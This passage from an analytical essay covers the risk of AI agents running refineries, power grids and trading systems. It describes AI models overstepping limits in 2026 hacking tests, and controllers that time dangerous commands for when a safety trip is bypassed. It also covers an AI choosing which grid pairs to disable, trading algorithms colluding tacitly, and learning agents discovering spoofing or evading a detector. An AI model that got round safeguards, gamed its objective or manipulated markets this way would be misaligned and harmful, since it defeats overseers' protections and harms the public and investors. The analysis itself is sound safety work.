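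Sceptics can also cite the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's four cases and AISI's incident all happened in hacking exercises with the normal filters off, and mistakes in the set-up contributed to many of them. The testers had told the models to attack something, which a refinery's operators would not do. In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, the agents took no action against outsiders. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no goals beyond the assigned task, while AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

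Ordinary unreliability, by contrast, needs no special conditions. Language models invent facts and misread instructions in everyday work, and Hägele and colleagues found that the errors of several 2025 models became less consistent as tasks grew longer. On this argument, an owner who can afford only one improvement would do better to check the AI's routine output than to guard against a hidden objective that nobody has observed in a plant.

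### Replies to the sceptics

"Contrived" fairly describes a sandbox that a company weakened on purpose, but it fits the July incidents less well, because testers gave the models false information about their surroundings by mistake. Plants contain similar mistakes, such as an outdated drawing or a test network that someone has connected to live equipment. Grid operators also run many simulations, and an agent that explained away signs that it was operating the real grid could do serious damage.

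The argument that flawed systems fail in less important work first also has a gap, because a trial run may never include the situation that exposes the flaw. Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but those tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company then found the problem, added tests for it and released models that misbehaved less often. That is a good answer for software that a company can correct after an early failure, but on a transmission grid the first failure could be the one the owner most needed to prevent.

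Khlaaf's point about settings is correct, but it applies to good results as well as bad ones. If a 39 per cent rate in a hacking test is weak evidence about a refinery, so is a 3.1 per cent rate. Her argument is a reason for owners to analyse their own plants, and that analysis still has to include the ways an agent might get round a limit.

Rare attempts to get round a safeguard can cause more harm than frequent ordinary errors. Suppose that an agent makes 100 ordinary mistakes a year and that the protective layers stop all but one in 10,000 of them. Ordinary mistakes then cause an average of 0.01 accidents a year. Suppose also that the agent tries to get round a safeguard once every ten years, and that half of these attempts succeed and cause an accident. They add an average of 0.05 accidents a year, five times as many as ordinary mistakes, even though they are a thousand times rarer. This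 result depends heavily on the assumed success rate, which nobody has measured in a plant.

The sceptics have good reason to doubt that an agent would have lasting goals of its own, since neither Anthropic's incidents nor AISI's require that explanation. They have less reason to doubt that an agent might overstep its limits to finish an assigned task, because testers have seen that repeatedly in models from more than one developer. A utility that gives a language-model agent access to its systems should plan for this milder kind of misalignment, even if it considers the stronger kind far-fetched.

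### Why a clean record settles little

An agent oversteps its limits only when it has an occasion to do so, such as a task that it cannot finish within them. Let s be the number of such occasions a year at one plant, and p the chance that the agent oversteps on each. If the occasions arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a clean record after t years is

e^(−spt)

Suppose that serious occasions arise once every five years, so s is 0.2. An agent that oversteps on 30 per cent of them would have a 79 per cent chance of a clean record after four years, compared with 98 per cent for an agent that oversteps on 3 per cent. An owner who first thought the two agents equally likely should now put the odds at only about 55 to 45 in favour of the safer one. Four years of trouble-free operation at one plant are therefore very little evidence of how an agent will behave on a serious occasion,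 though they are good evidence about ordinary days.

Pooling records from many plants helps. With ten plants, the chance that all stay clean for four years is 9 per cent for the worse agent and 79 per cent for the better one, so a clean record at all ten moves the odds to nearly nine to one in favour of the better one. This assumes the plants face separate occasions. If all ten are in one region and the only serious occasion is a heatwave that affects them all, the ten records may provide little more evidence than one.

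The measured rate of harmful behaviour also depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. In its replication of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The rates differ so much because the vast majority of the transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. A utility that reported only incidents per million commands could therefore make a dangerous agent look safe.

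Severe events are also easy to miss in a short record because their cost comes all at once. A blackout that costs $2 billion and happens once in 1,000 years costs an average of $2 million a year, but there is a 99.6 per cent chance that the utility will have paid nothing after four years.

### Deployment data that would narrow the dispute

Counting accidents could take decades to show how likely wrong-goal behaviour is. Records of how agents respond to refused commands could help much sooner. When a control system refuses a command, the agent can either stop and report the refusal or try to reach the same result another way. A plant might see several refusals a week, even if serious opportunities for wrong-goal behaviour arise only once in five years. Owners could publish the number of refusals and the share after which the agent tried another route.

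If agents at dozens of sites met a total of 3,000 refusals and never tried to get round one, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that, under similar conditions, agents would try to get round fewer than about one refusal in 1,000. That would greatly strengthen the sceptics' case, while a rate close to the 3 per cent in Anthropic's weakened sandbox would weaken it. Agents may behave differently in an emergency than after a minor refusal, so owners would also need to stage some realistic emergencies in a simulator.

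A second useful comparison would follow one version of a model from the developer's tests into service. Owners could then learn whether 3.1 per cent of scenarios in a weakened sandbox corresponds to one attempt a month at a real plant or one a century. For reinforcement-learning controllers, the most useful data are the scoring formula and regular measurements that the controller doesn't use, such as the thickness of the heater's tubes.

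Outsiders would need enough access to check such figures. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents. Grids and refineries have no obvious equivalent. Their owners have good reason to keep detailed logs private, because an attacker could use them to learn which commands a plant refuses. A regulator could instead collect the logs in confidence and publish only the counts, along with the hours of operation and the model versions involved.

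## Whether protective layers still multiply when failures are chosen

However likely wrong-goal behaviour is, an owner relies on the protective layers around the AI to keep a bad command from causing an accident. Engineers multiply the layers' probabilities of failure, as in the earlier heater calculation, but this is correct only if the layers fail independently. A controller with the wrong goal can violate that condition far more thoroughly than a drifting thermometer can by accident, because the controller's commands may depend on which layers are working.

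### Three layers on a heater

Suppose that the danger this time is pressure. If the AI burns too much fuel, oil boils inside the heater's tubes, the pressure rises and a tube can burst. Behind the operator's alarm and the safety trip there is now a third layer, a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. Chemical engineers call the calculation *layer of protection analysis*. If the AI sends a dangerous command once in ten years, it runs as follows:

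0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005

The first number is the yearly rate of dangerous commands. The others are the probabilities that the operator, the trip and the relief valve fail when needed. The result is 5 bursts in 10 million years.

These figures are illustrative but typical. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to respond correctly, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care can achieve. A screening table from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, gives a 0.01 chance of failure for a properly designed and inspected relief valve. HSE doesn't let an owner claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, or about one every 11 years, so one dangerous command a decade is close to the best an owner could claim.

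Now suppose the AI also supplies the reading that sets off the alarm, and the dangerous command comes while the trip is out of service.

| Situation | Operator fails | Trip fails | Relief valve fails | Bursts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer is independent | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 in 10 million |
| The AI feeds the alarm | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 in a million |
| The AI feeds the alarm and the trip is out of service | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |

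The risk in the bottom row is 2,000 times that in the top row, although no equipment has become less reliable. Multiplying is still correct if each number is the chance that a layer fails *given* the command and the failure of the layers before it. Test records instead give a layer's average failure rate across all its tests.

### Common-cause failure

In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several protective layers at once. A power cut can silence an alarm and stop a cooling pump. A technician with a faulty reference instrument can miscalibrate every thermometer on a heater. Safety engineers have known about such failures for decades and already correct for part of the problem.

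For duplicate parts, they use the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that also strike its twin. Suppose the trip has two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the fuel, and each fails to close 0.005 of the time. If the valves were independent, both would fail 0.000025 of the time. If 5 per cent of failures affect both, the figure is about

0.05 × 0.005 + (0.95 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00027

so the second valve makes the trip about 18 times more reliable, not 200 times. Maintenance records from petroleum plants suggest that the shared fraction is higher than many data sources assume.

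Engineers mostly handle different layers with rules about what an owner may count as protection. In teaching slides from Purdue University, analysts may credit the operator only once, and only if the operator has about 20 minutes to respond. In AIChE's table, the control system counts as a layer only if it had no part in starting the accident. HSE is stricter. It treats control-system failure as a cause of a hazard and never counts the control system as protection against it. HSE also cites industry guidance that safety-related alarms should be independent of the control system.

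An analyst who followed these rules would not have counted the operator as a protective layer for a heater whose AI feeds its own alarm. That holds under the malfunction framing too, because one thermometer that reads low can both mislead the AI and silence the alarm. The rules therefore deal with the factor of 10 in the table, but they do much less about the remaining factor of 200, which comes from the timing of the command. HSE asks plants to authorise, record and review any override of a trip. This should make the periods when the trip is out of service few and short, but it can't stop a command from arriving during one.

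### Commands that arrive at the worst moment

Suppose technicians bypass the whole trip for one hour a year to test it. A command that arrives at random has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of falling in that hour, so the bypass hardly changes the trip's 0.005 probability of failure. If the AI sends its dangerous commands only during the bypass, that probability is 1.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a human equivalent, a hypothetical attacker who acts only on a day when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. An analyst who doesn't know the threshold cannot say how likely an attack is to succeed, however well they understand the defences.

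A controller can behave this way without any plan to cause harm. Suppose its score rewards throughput and deducts points for shutdowns, and its inputs include a signal showing when the trip is off. If firing hard earns 5 points but carries a 10 per cent chance of a shutdown that deducts 100, it is worth −5 points on average while the trip is on. With the trip off, there is no shutdown penalty, so firing hard is worth +5. Training would favour firing hard during tests. Engineers could remove the signal, but the controller might still infer from other readings that a test is under way.

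*Cyber LOPA* takes a step towards including such cases. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) is a version of layer of protection analysis for plants that hackers might attack, and it points out that existing analyses in effect set the probability of every security failure to zero. It adds terms for attacks on the safety system, including attacks that link it with the control system. A simplified version shows how much such a term can matter. Let a be the chance that whatever caused the dangerous command has also disabled the trip. The trip then fails with probability

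a + (1 − a) × 0.005

If a is 5 per cent, the result is about 0.055. That is eleven times the figure from valve tests, and a better valve would barely lower it.

The relief valve's failure probability stays at 0.01 throughout because it has no data connection and responds only to pressure. This is a strong argument for simple mechanical devices, but they have limits. If the AI also schedules maintenance, it could postpone the valve's inspection, making a hidden failure more likely. The valve also has to be large enough, and an optimiser might find a combination of high fuel and low oil flow that the engineer who sized it never considered. A relief valve also doesn't help with tubes that slowly thin at normal pressure.

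### From a failure rate to a degree of belief

Under the misalignment framing, the first number in the calculation, 0.1 dangerous commands a year, also becomes a measure of how strongly the owner believes that the controller is unsafe. HSE expects owners to support a control system's failure rate with operating experience, reliability analysis or industry data, which makes sense for faults that arise at a fairly steady rate. But training either has or hasn't given the controller a goal that leads to the dangerous command in a certain situation, and the owner doesn't know which.

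The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty in flood analysis, the natural randomness of river flow and analysts' limited knowledge of it, since flow records seldom cover more than a century. Even in mature fields, it is not uncommon for limited knowledge to leave an estimate uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. For a controller that may have the wrong goal, nearly all the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and analysts have no comparably long record to work from.

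The difference matters most to an owner with many heaters. Suppose a company runs 100 of them on copies of the same AI and expects an average of one dangerous command a year in total. If the commands come from independent faults, the company will have none in about 37 per cent of years and more than four in fewer than 1 per cent. The company would expect the same average if it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that every copy had the same wrong goal and would act on it within the year. It would then have a 99 per cent chance of no dangerous commands and a 1 per cent chance of 100, which would overwhelm repair crews who could easily cope with four.

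With no failure record to go on, two careful engineers might put the probability that the same controller is misaligned at 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Their final risk estimates would differ a hundredfold, however accurately they had measured the valves' failure rates.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts in the United States argued about a very similar problem in the decade after the attacks of September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and others used the formula

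risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

in which threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. In 2006, DHS completed an assessment of 28 biological agents using a method from nuclear reactor safety. It drew event trees, diagrams that branch at each step of an attack, and experts supplied the probabilities. They did so even for the terrorists' own decisions.

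The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such formulas can misdirect spending on protection. One problem is that the formula omits correlations between its terms. In general,

average of (T × V) = (average T) × (average V) + covariance of T and V

For the heater, suppose that a dangerous command comes on one day in 100 and that the trip is out of service on one day in 100. The two coincide on one day in 10,000 if they are unrelated, but on one day in 100 if the command always comes on an outage day. Multiplying the two probabilities leaves out the covariance, which accounts for nearly all of the risk in the second case.

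The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the 2006 assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected mainly that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like natural disasters. The council wrote that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", so analysts should work out what the adversary would do from what it wants and can observe. The council also found mathematical errors and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

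In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other members of the council's committee illustrated the objection with the September 2001 attacks. They argued that experts would have assigned small probabilities to the choices of target and weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than the objection itself, because a small probability for one particular plot may have been reasonable beforehand, and a complete analysis would add up the risks from many such plots.

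In a reply commissioned by DHS, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell reported in May 2008 that five of the seven risk experts they had polled agreed that event trees and probabilities are useful for terrorism risk. The other two wanted to add further methods without discarding these. In an accompanying note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from that of a natural disaster. They added that analysts can reassess it when defences change, and that experts can often say which of two attacks is likelier even when they can't estimate the probability of either. In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues also defended these methods but accepted that terrorists may adapt to defensive measures.

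The poll was limited evidence about the 2006 assessment, because it asked about the methods in general and some of the experts may not have known the assessment. The two sides also disagreed less than their tone suggested. The council had objected to relying *exclusively* on experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions, and recommended other models in addition to event trees.

Brown and Cox answered with small worked examples. In one, everyone believes that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and a successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths to 200,000 for each. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the attack likelier to succeed would put everything into stopping B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand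 whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, guarding only against B saves an average of 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000. Planning around the attack that looks likelier to succeed now saves fewer lives because the attacker will know more when choosing.

Another example shows how a record of past attacks can mislead.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
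|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50 per cent) | 10 of 11 (91 per cent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 per cent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 per cent) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46 per cent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 per cent) |

A defender who saw only the totals would think A four times as dangerous, although B works better for both groups. Extra protection against A would push attackers towards B, which succeeds more often. The record of a safety trip has a similar weakness, because it comes mostly from tests and ordinary faults and may be a poor guide to how the trip would handle the demands a skilled optimiser would create.

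Responding to the point about the analyst's state of knowledge, Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot allow for facts that only the attacker knows, however carefully they state their assumptions. In its 2010 review, the National Research Council took a position between the two sides. It judged the formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, though it considered DHS's models of natural hazards close to the state of the art. It wrote that analysts could in principle estimate how the three terms depend on one another and still multiply them, but that feedback between defence and attack is harder to represent. The National Academies, the council's parent organisation, later gave the formula's defenders more support, finding that event trees and expert judgement can yield useful insights about the security of nuclear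 plants, though the estimates may be very uncertain.

The critics are right that failure probabilities measured in ordinary operation can't be multiplied together when the AI running a plant can choose when to act, but an event tree is still a good way to find the moments it might choose, as the defenders say. A plant's owner also has advantages over a government facing terrorists. The owner controls what information the AI receives, and can copy the AI and run it through a thousand simulated outages of the trip system. These runs would give an estimate of how likely the AI is to cause harm during such an outage, which is the conditional probability the calculation needs, as long as the AI can't tell the simulator from the plant.

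### Choosing an improvement without a probability of attack

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation when a defender cannot estimate the adversary's choices. The defender lists the plausible possibilities and picks the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. The table below applies this to the heater, starting from a design in which the AI feeds the alarm and technicians bypass the trip for one hour a year. In both columns, the AI sends one dangerous command every ten years.

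| Improvement | Bursts per million years if commands come at random | Bursts per million years if they come only when the trip is bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1,000 |
| Second shut-off valve in the trip | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Alarm with its own sensor | 0.5 | 100 |
| Fuel locked off during the bypass | 5 | 5 |
| Separate alarm and fuel lock | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An owner who expects random faults would buy the second valve and see no point in the lock. If the AI acts only during the bypass, the second valve adds no protection and the lock is the best single purchase. The figure of 5 in the lock's row assumes that an AI blocked during the bypass sends its commands at other times, when the trip is working. Robust optimisation therefore favours the lock, although it loses at least an hour's production a year. Adding a separate alarm makes the layers' protection multiply again in both columns, but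 only if the AI can't release the lock or alter the alarm's sensor.

### The N-1 rule and chosen combinations on a grid

Grid planners also rely on faults being unrelated. Under the N-1 rule, a grid of N elements must stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. The rule works well because unrelated faults rarely coincide, and operators usually have time to adjust the grid before the next one. Planners make some exceptions for elements that are likely to fail together, such as two circuits on the same towers.

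A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Suppose that 50 of the pairs would cause a blackout. When two unrelated faults coincide, they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of those pairs. An AI that chose which pair to disable could cause a blackout every time, even on a grid that complied with the N-1 rule.

Network studies give some idea of how much it matters whether failures are chosen. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated 40 areas of a North American grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes (points where lines meet). When they removed a node, the model rerouted the power according to the laws of physics, disconnected any overloaded lines and repeated the process until the grid settled.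 Removing ten nodes at random caused an average blackout of 20 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the ten that carried the most power and 5 per cent for the ten that carried the least.

Other studies support the same conclusion but use cruder measures. *The Power Grid as a Complex Network* (2011), a survey, reports that networks break up after far fewer removals if researchers target the most connected or most central nodes instead of choosing nodes at random. In *Decreased resilience in power grids under dynamically induced vulnerabilities* (2020), a simulation of one national grid reached a total blackout after about 30 targeted removals, compared with about 62 random ones. Choosing targets by a different ranking of the nodes was no more effective than random removal.

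Some of this evidence deserves caution, and the 72 per cent figure is not a forecast of what a dispatch agent could do. Hines and colleagues warn that models of connections alone can be misleading, because electricity doesn't simply flow to the nearest neighbour of a failed node. In their simulations, many disturbances that barely affected connections between generators and the rest of the network caused very large blackouts. Removing whole nodes is also more drastic than most commands an AI could send, and operators can often reverse a switching command.

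The results show that the damage depends on knowing which elements matter. Storm damage isn't guided by that knowledge, and outside attackers may have to work to get it, but an AI that dispatches power needs a good model of the grid to do its job.

Such an AI could also weaken the grid without trying to cause a blackout. Suppose three lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, connect a power station to a city. The N-1 rule allows them to carry 200 megawatts in total, because any two could carry 100 each if the third failed. The rule sets a minimum standard, but optimisers tend to go right up to the limit it allows, so an AI scored only on cost would use all 200 whenever the station's power was cheap. If two lines then failed, the last would have to carry twice its limit. A cautious dispatcher might have kept the total at 120, leaving the last line only 20 per cent overloaded and giving operators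 some time to act.

Planners can't examine every combination of failures, but they may not need to. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2018) modelled a large North American grid under many operating conditions and found that a few central components fail repeatedly in its cascades. Hines and colleagues suggest that defending the busiest and best-connected substations is probably cost-effective. A grid company could also use a short list of these components to decide which elements an AI may never switch in combination. It would have to update the list as conditions changed, and test it against both random combinations and ones an optimiser had searched for.

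## Trading halts, order limits and kill switches

A grid company can list the lines that an AI must never switch off together. An exchange can't list forbidden orders in the same way, because an order that is harmless in a calm market can trigger a sharp sell-off in a volatile one. Market safeguards instead block or stop trading when a price, order size or accumulated position passes a limit. Regulators wrote most of these safeguards after accidents. The safeguards work fairly well against runaway software, but much less well against software that has found a profitable strategy its owner never intended.

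### Who can stop trading, and when

American exchanges use two kinds of trading halt. A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A single-stock halt depends on a band around the stock's average price over the last five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, the band runs from $38 to $42, and the exchange allows no trades outside it. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $38 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

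| Safeguard | Who operates it | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt (US) | Exchanges | S&P 500 down 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 pm | All stocks pause for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt (US) | Exchanges | S&P 500 down 20 per cent at any time | The market closes for the day |
| Single-stock halt (US) | Exchanges | Price stuck for 15 seconds at the edge of its band: 5 per cent for large companies, 10 per cent for most others above $3 | The stock pauses for at least 5 minutes |
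| Pre-trade limits (US Rule 15c3-5) | Brokers | An order breaches the broker's limits on credit, capital, price or size, or looks like a duplicate | The broker rejects the order |
| Kill function (EU) | Trading firms | The firm decides that there is an emergency | The firm cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders |

The bands are wider for low-priced shares, and they double for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the day. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, each broker chooses its own limits, but the checks must run automatically before an order reaches the exchange, and the broker must control them itself. EU rules have required the kill function since 2018, along with caps on the price, size and number of a firm's orders. European exchanges must also be able to halt trading, at thresholds they set themselves.

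### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures markets, traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. Fast trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The program worked as instructed, but its instructions took no account of the price.

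The market-wide halt then required a 10 per cent fall in a different index, and the fall stopped just short of that. A five-second automatic pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the slide in futures. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. This is only one episode, but it remains the best example of a trading halt working.

Individual shares had no common pause of this kind. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically after the sudden price moves, as their owners intended. This protected each firm but made the market worse, because buyers became scarce. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before, some at a cent a share.

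Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with *spoofing* in the same futures market on the day of the crash. A spoofer places orders and cancels them before they trade, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. The official account of the accident did not identify him, and researchers still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

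### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012 it introduced new software for routing orders, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which was still on that server. The old function kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

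The SEC found that Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The account ended up with positions worth several billion dollars. A working limit would have stopped the orders early, regardless of what caused them.

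Price-based halts were a poor substitute. Knight built up large positions in 154 stocks, and the SEC found that Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent in 75 of them. Knight lost money in many of the others without moving prices enough to attract attention.

A kill function would have helped only if someone had used it promptly. At Knight's average rate of loss, about $10 million a minute, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The EU rule refers to cancelling unexecuted orders, so a firm in Knight's position would also have to stop its software from sending new ones, and it would still own whatever it had already bought.

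Order limits can also stop only part of a mistaken order. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm that divided it into slices, each of which looked much more reasonable than the whole. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

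### When halts added to the disorder

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American markets opened sharply lower. The S&P 500 dropped by about 5 per cent, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. But the single-stock rule halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, an average of nearly three each.

Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had not yet opened or were halted, so dealers could neither value the baskets nor hedge their risk. They cut back their trading, the funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, and more halts followed. Some halts also stopped trading while prices were recovering.

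The rule worked as written for each security, but applying it to hundreds of linked securities at once caused trouble. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen a stock after a halt. If buyers and sellers are still too far apart, the halt now continues while the range of acceptable prices widens, which makes a second halt immediately afterwards less likely.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

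Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may sell early, and if enough of them do so, the halt arrives sooner. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. A possible example occurred in China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the market fell to the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening after the first pause. The authorities abandoned the system after four trading days. However, the bad news that caused the first 5 per cent fall might well have caused the next 2 even without the rule.

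Studies give mixed evidence on whether prices accelerate as they near a limit. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated as they neared the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the magnet effect of price limits*, found no such acceleration in Spain, where a stock that hits its limit goes into a short auction instead of stopping altogether. After the American market hit the 7 per cent threshold four times in March 2020, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, four halts are a small sample, and the group was judging its own industry's rules.

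The risk of being unable to trade during a halt probably matters more than the threshold that triggers it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who cut their holdings before a closure because they won't be able to adjust them during it. They have a much stronger reason to do this if the market will close for the rest of the day than if it will pause for five minutes.

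### Collusion without an agreement

All these cases involved mistakes or panic. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied what happens when trading algorithms work well. They simulated a market in which a few learning traders know what an asset is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker (a dealer who quotes prices to everyone) sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. Each learning trader earns

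profit = (true value − price) × quantity bought

Buying more pushes up the price, which reduces everyone's profit. The figures below are illustrative and follow from the formulas in the paper. In this example, an asset that usually trades at $100 is really worth $103, there are two informed traders, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

| Behaviour | Shares each trader buys | Price | Profit for each |
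|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 100 | $102.00 | $100 |
| They act as a cartel | 75 | $101.50 | $112.50 |
| One breaks ranks | 112 and 75 | $101.87 | $127 and $85 |

Each trader does best by defecting from the cartel, so the cartel should be unstable unless defecting has consequences. Dou and colleagues measured how close the algorithms came to a cartel on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). When random trading was light, two algorithms averaged about 0.75, with profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. Nobody had told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through the market.

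The algorithms earned their extra profit by reacting to the last price. They traded cautiously as long as it had moved only moderately. After a large move, which usually meant that someone had bought or sold too much, both traded aggressively for a period or two and then returned to caution. When the researchers tested this by adding unexpected trades, small ones brought no reaction, while medium and large ones set off punishments of similar strength. When they removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit vanished.

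When random trading was heavy, prices revealed too little for this strategy to work, but profits still rose above the competitive level because of a flaw in how the algorithms learn. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation and updates it after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest result

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight given to the latest result, at 0.01, and that result includes the estimated value of the situation that follows. Suppose cautious trading is always worth 100, while aggressive trading is worth 105 on average but each result is 1,000 above or below that average. One bad result cuts the estimate for aggressive trading from 105 to 95, which is lower than the estimate for caution, so the algorithm stops trading aggressively and rarely finds out that the estimate is too low. One good result raises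 the estimate to 115, but the algorithm then keeps trading aggressively and corrects the error. When two algorithms learn this way, both end up too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution. When the researchers forced one of them to abandon its cautious strategy in this setting, the other did not respond.

Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence", which resembles competent pursuit of a goal, and the second "artificial stupidity", which is closer to a malfunction. Yet both made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so ordinary orders moved the price more. A regulator who saw only the profits could not tell which route had produced them.

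Neither route is likely to trigger a trading halt. In the example above, the colluding traders move the price by $1.50 instead of $2, so the market looks calmer than it would under competition. Their orders are also smaller and pass any limit on size. Even the punishments are just short spells of aggressive trading. The owners have no obvious reason to use a kill function either, since their algorithms are making more money than expected. This case does not fit easily into the usual definition of misalignment, because the firm asked for profit and got it, at the expense of other investors.

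The finance writer Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the paper by Dou and colleagues describes none. His objection to the word is fair, and it matters in court. Dou and colleagues point out that competition law looks for communication or shared intent, so it would probably miss the behaviour they describe. But investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour counts as collusion.

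A stronger reservation is that the experiments differed from real markets. The main ones had two learning traders, and adding more weakened the effect. The algorithms also needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle, which no firm could afford with real money. However, firms can train algorithms in simulators, and newer methods learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which algorithms that set product prices reached above-competitive levels after much less training. There is still no public evidence of the effect among learning traders on a real exchange.

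### Algorithms that discover manipulation

Other simulations have produced behaviour that would be illegal if a person did it deliberately. In *Can an AI perform market manipulation at its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta used a search method modelled on natural selection to evolve a trading strategy in an artificial market. The most profitable strategy the search found was to manipulate the price, although he had not asked for manipulation. The search could find this strategy because prices in the artificial market, unlike recorded prices, responded to the algorithm's orders.

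In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd wrote a program that spoofed and trained a second program to recognise the pattern. He then replaced the spoofer with a simple learning agent rewarded only for profit, and it discovered spoofing on its own. Finally, he lowered the agent's score whenever the recogniser detected spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less than it could have by spoofing.

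That is encouraging because it suggests a firm can correct this kind of objective without ruining its business. But the recogniser was trained on examples of one known trick. A more capable agent might find a form of manipulation those examples didn't cover, or learn to adjust its behaviour just enough to avoid detection.

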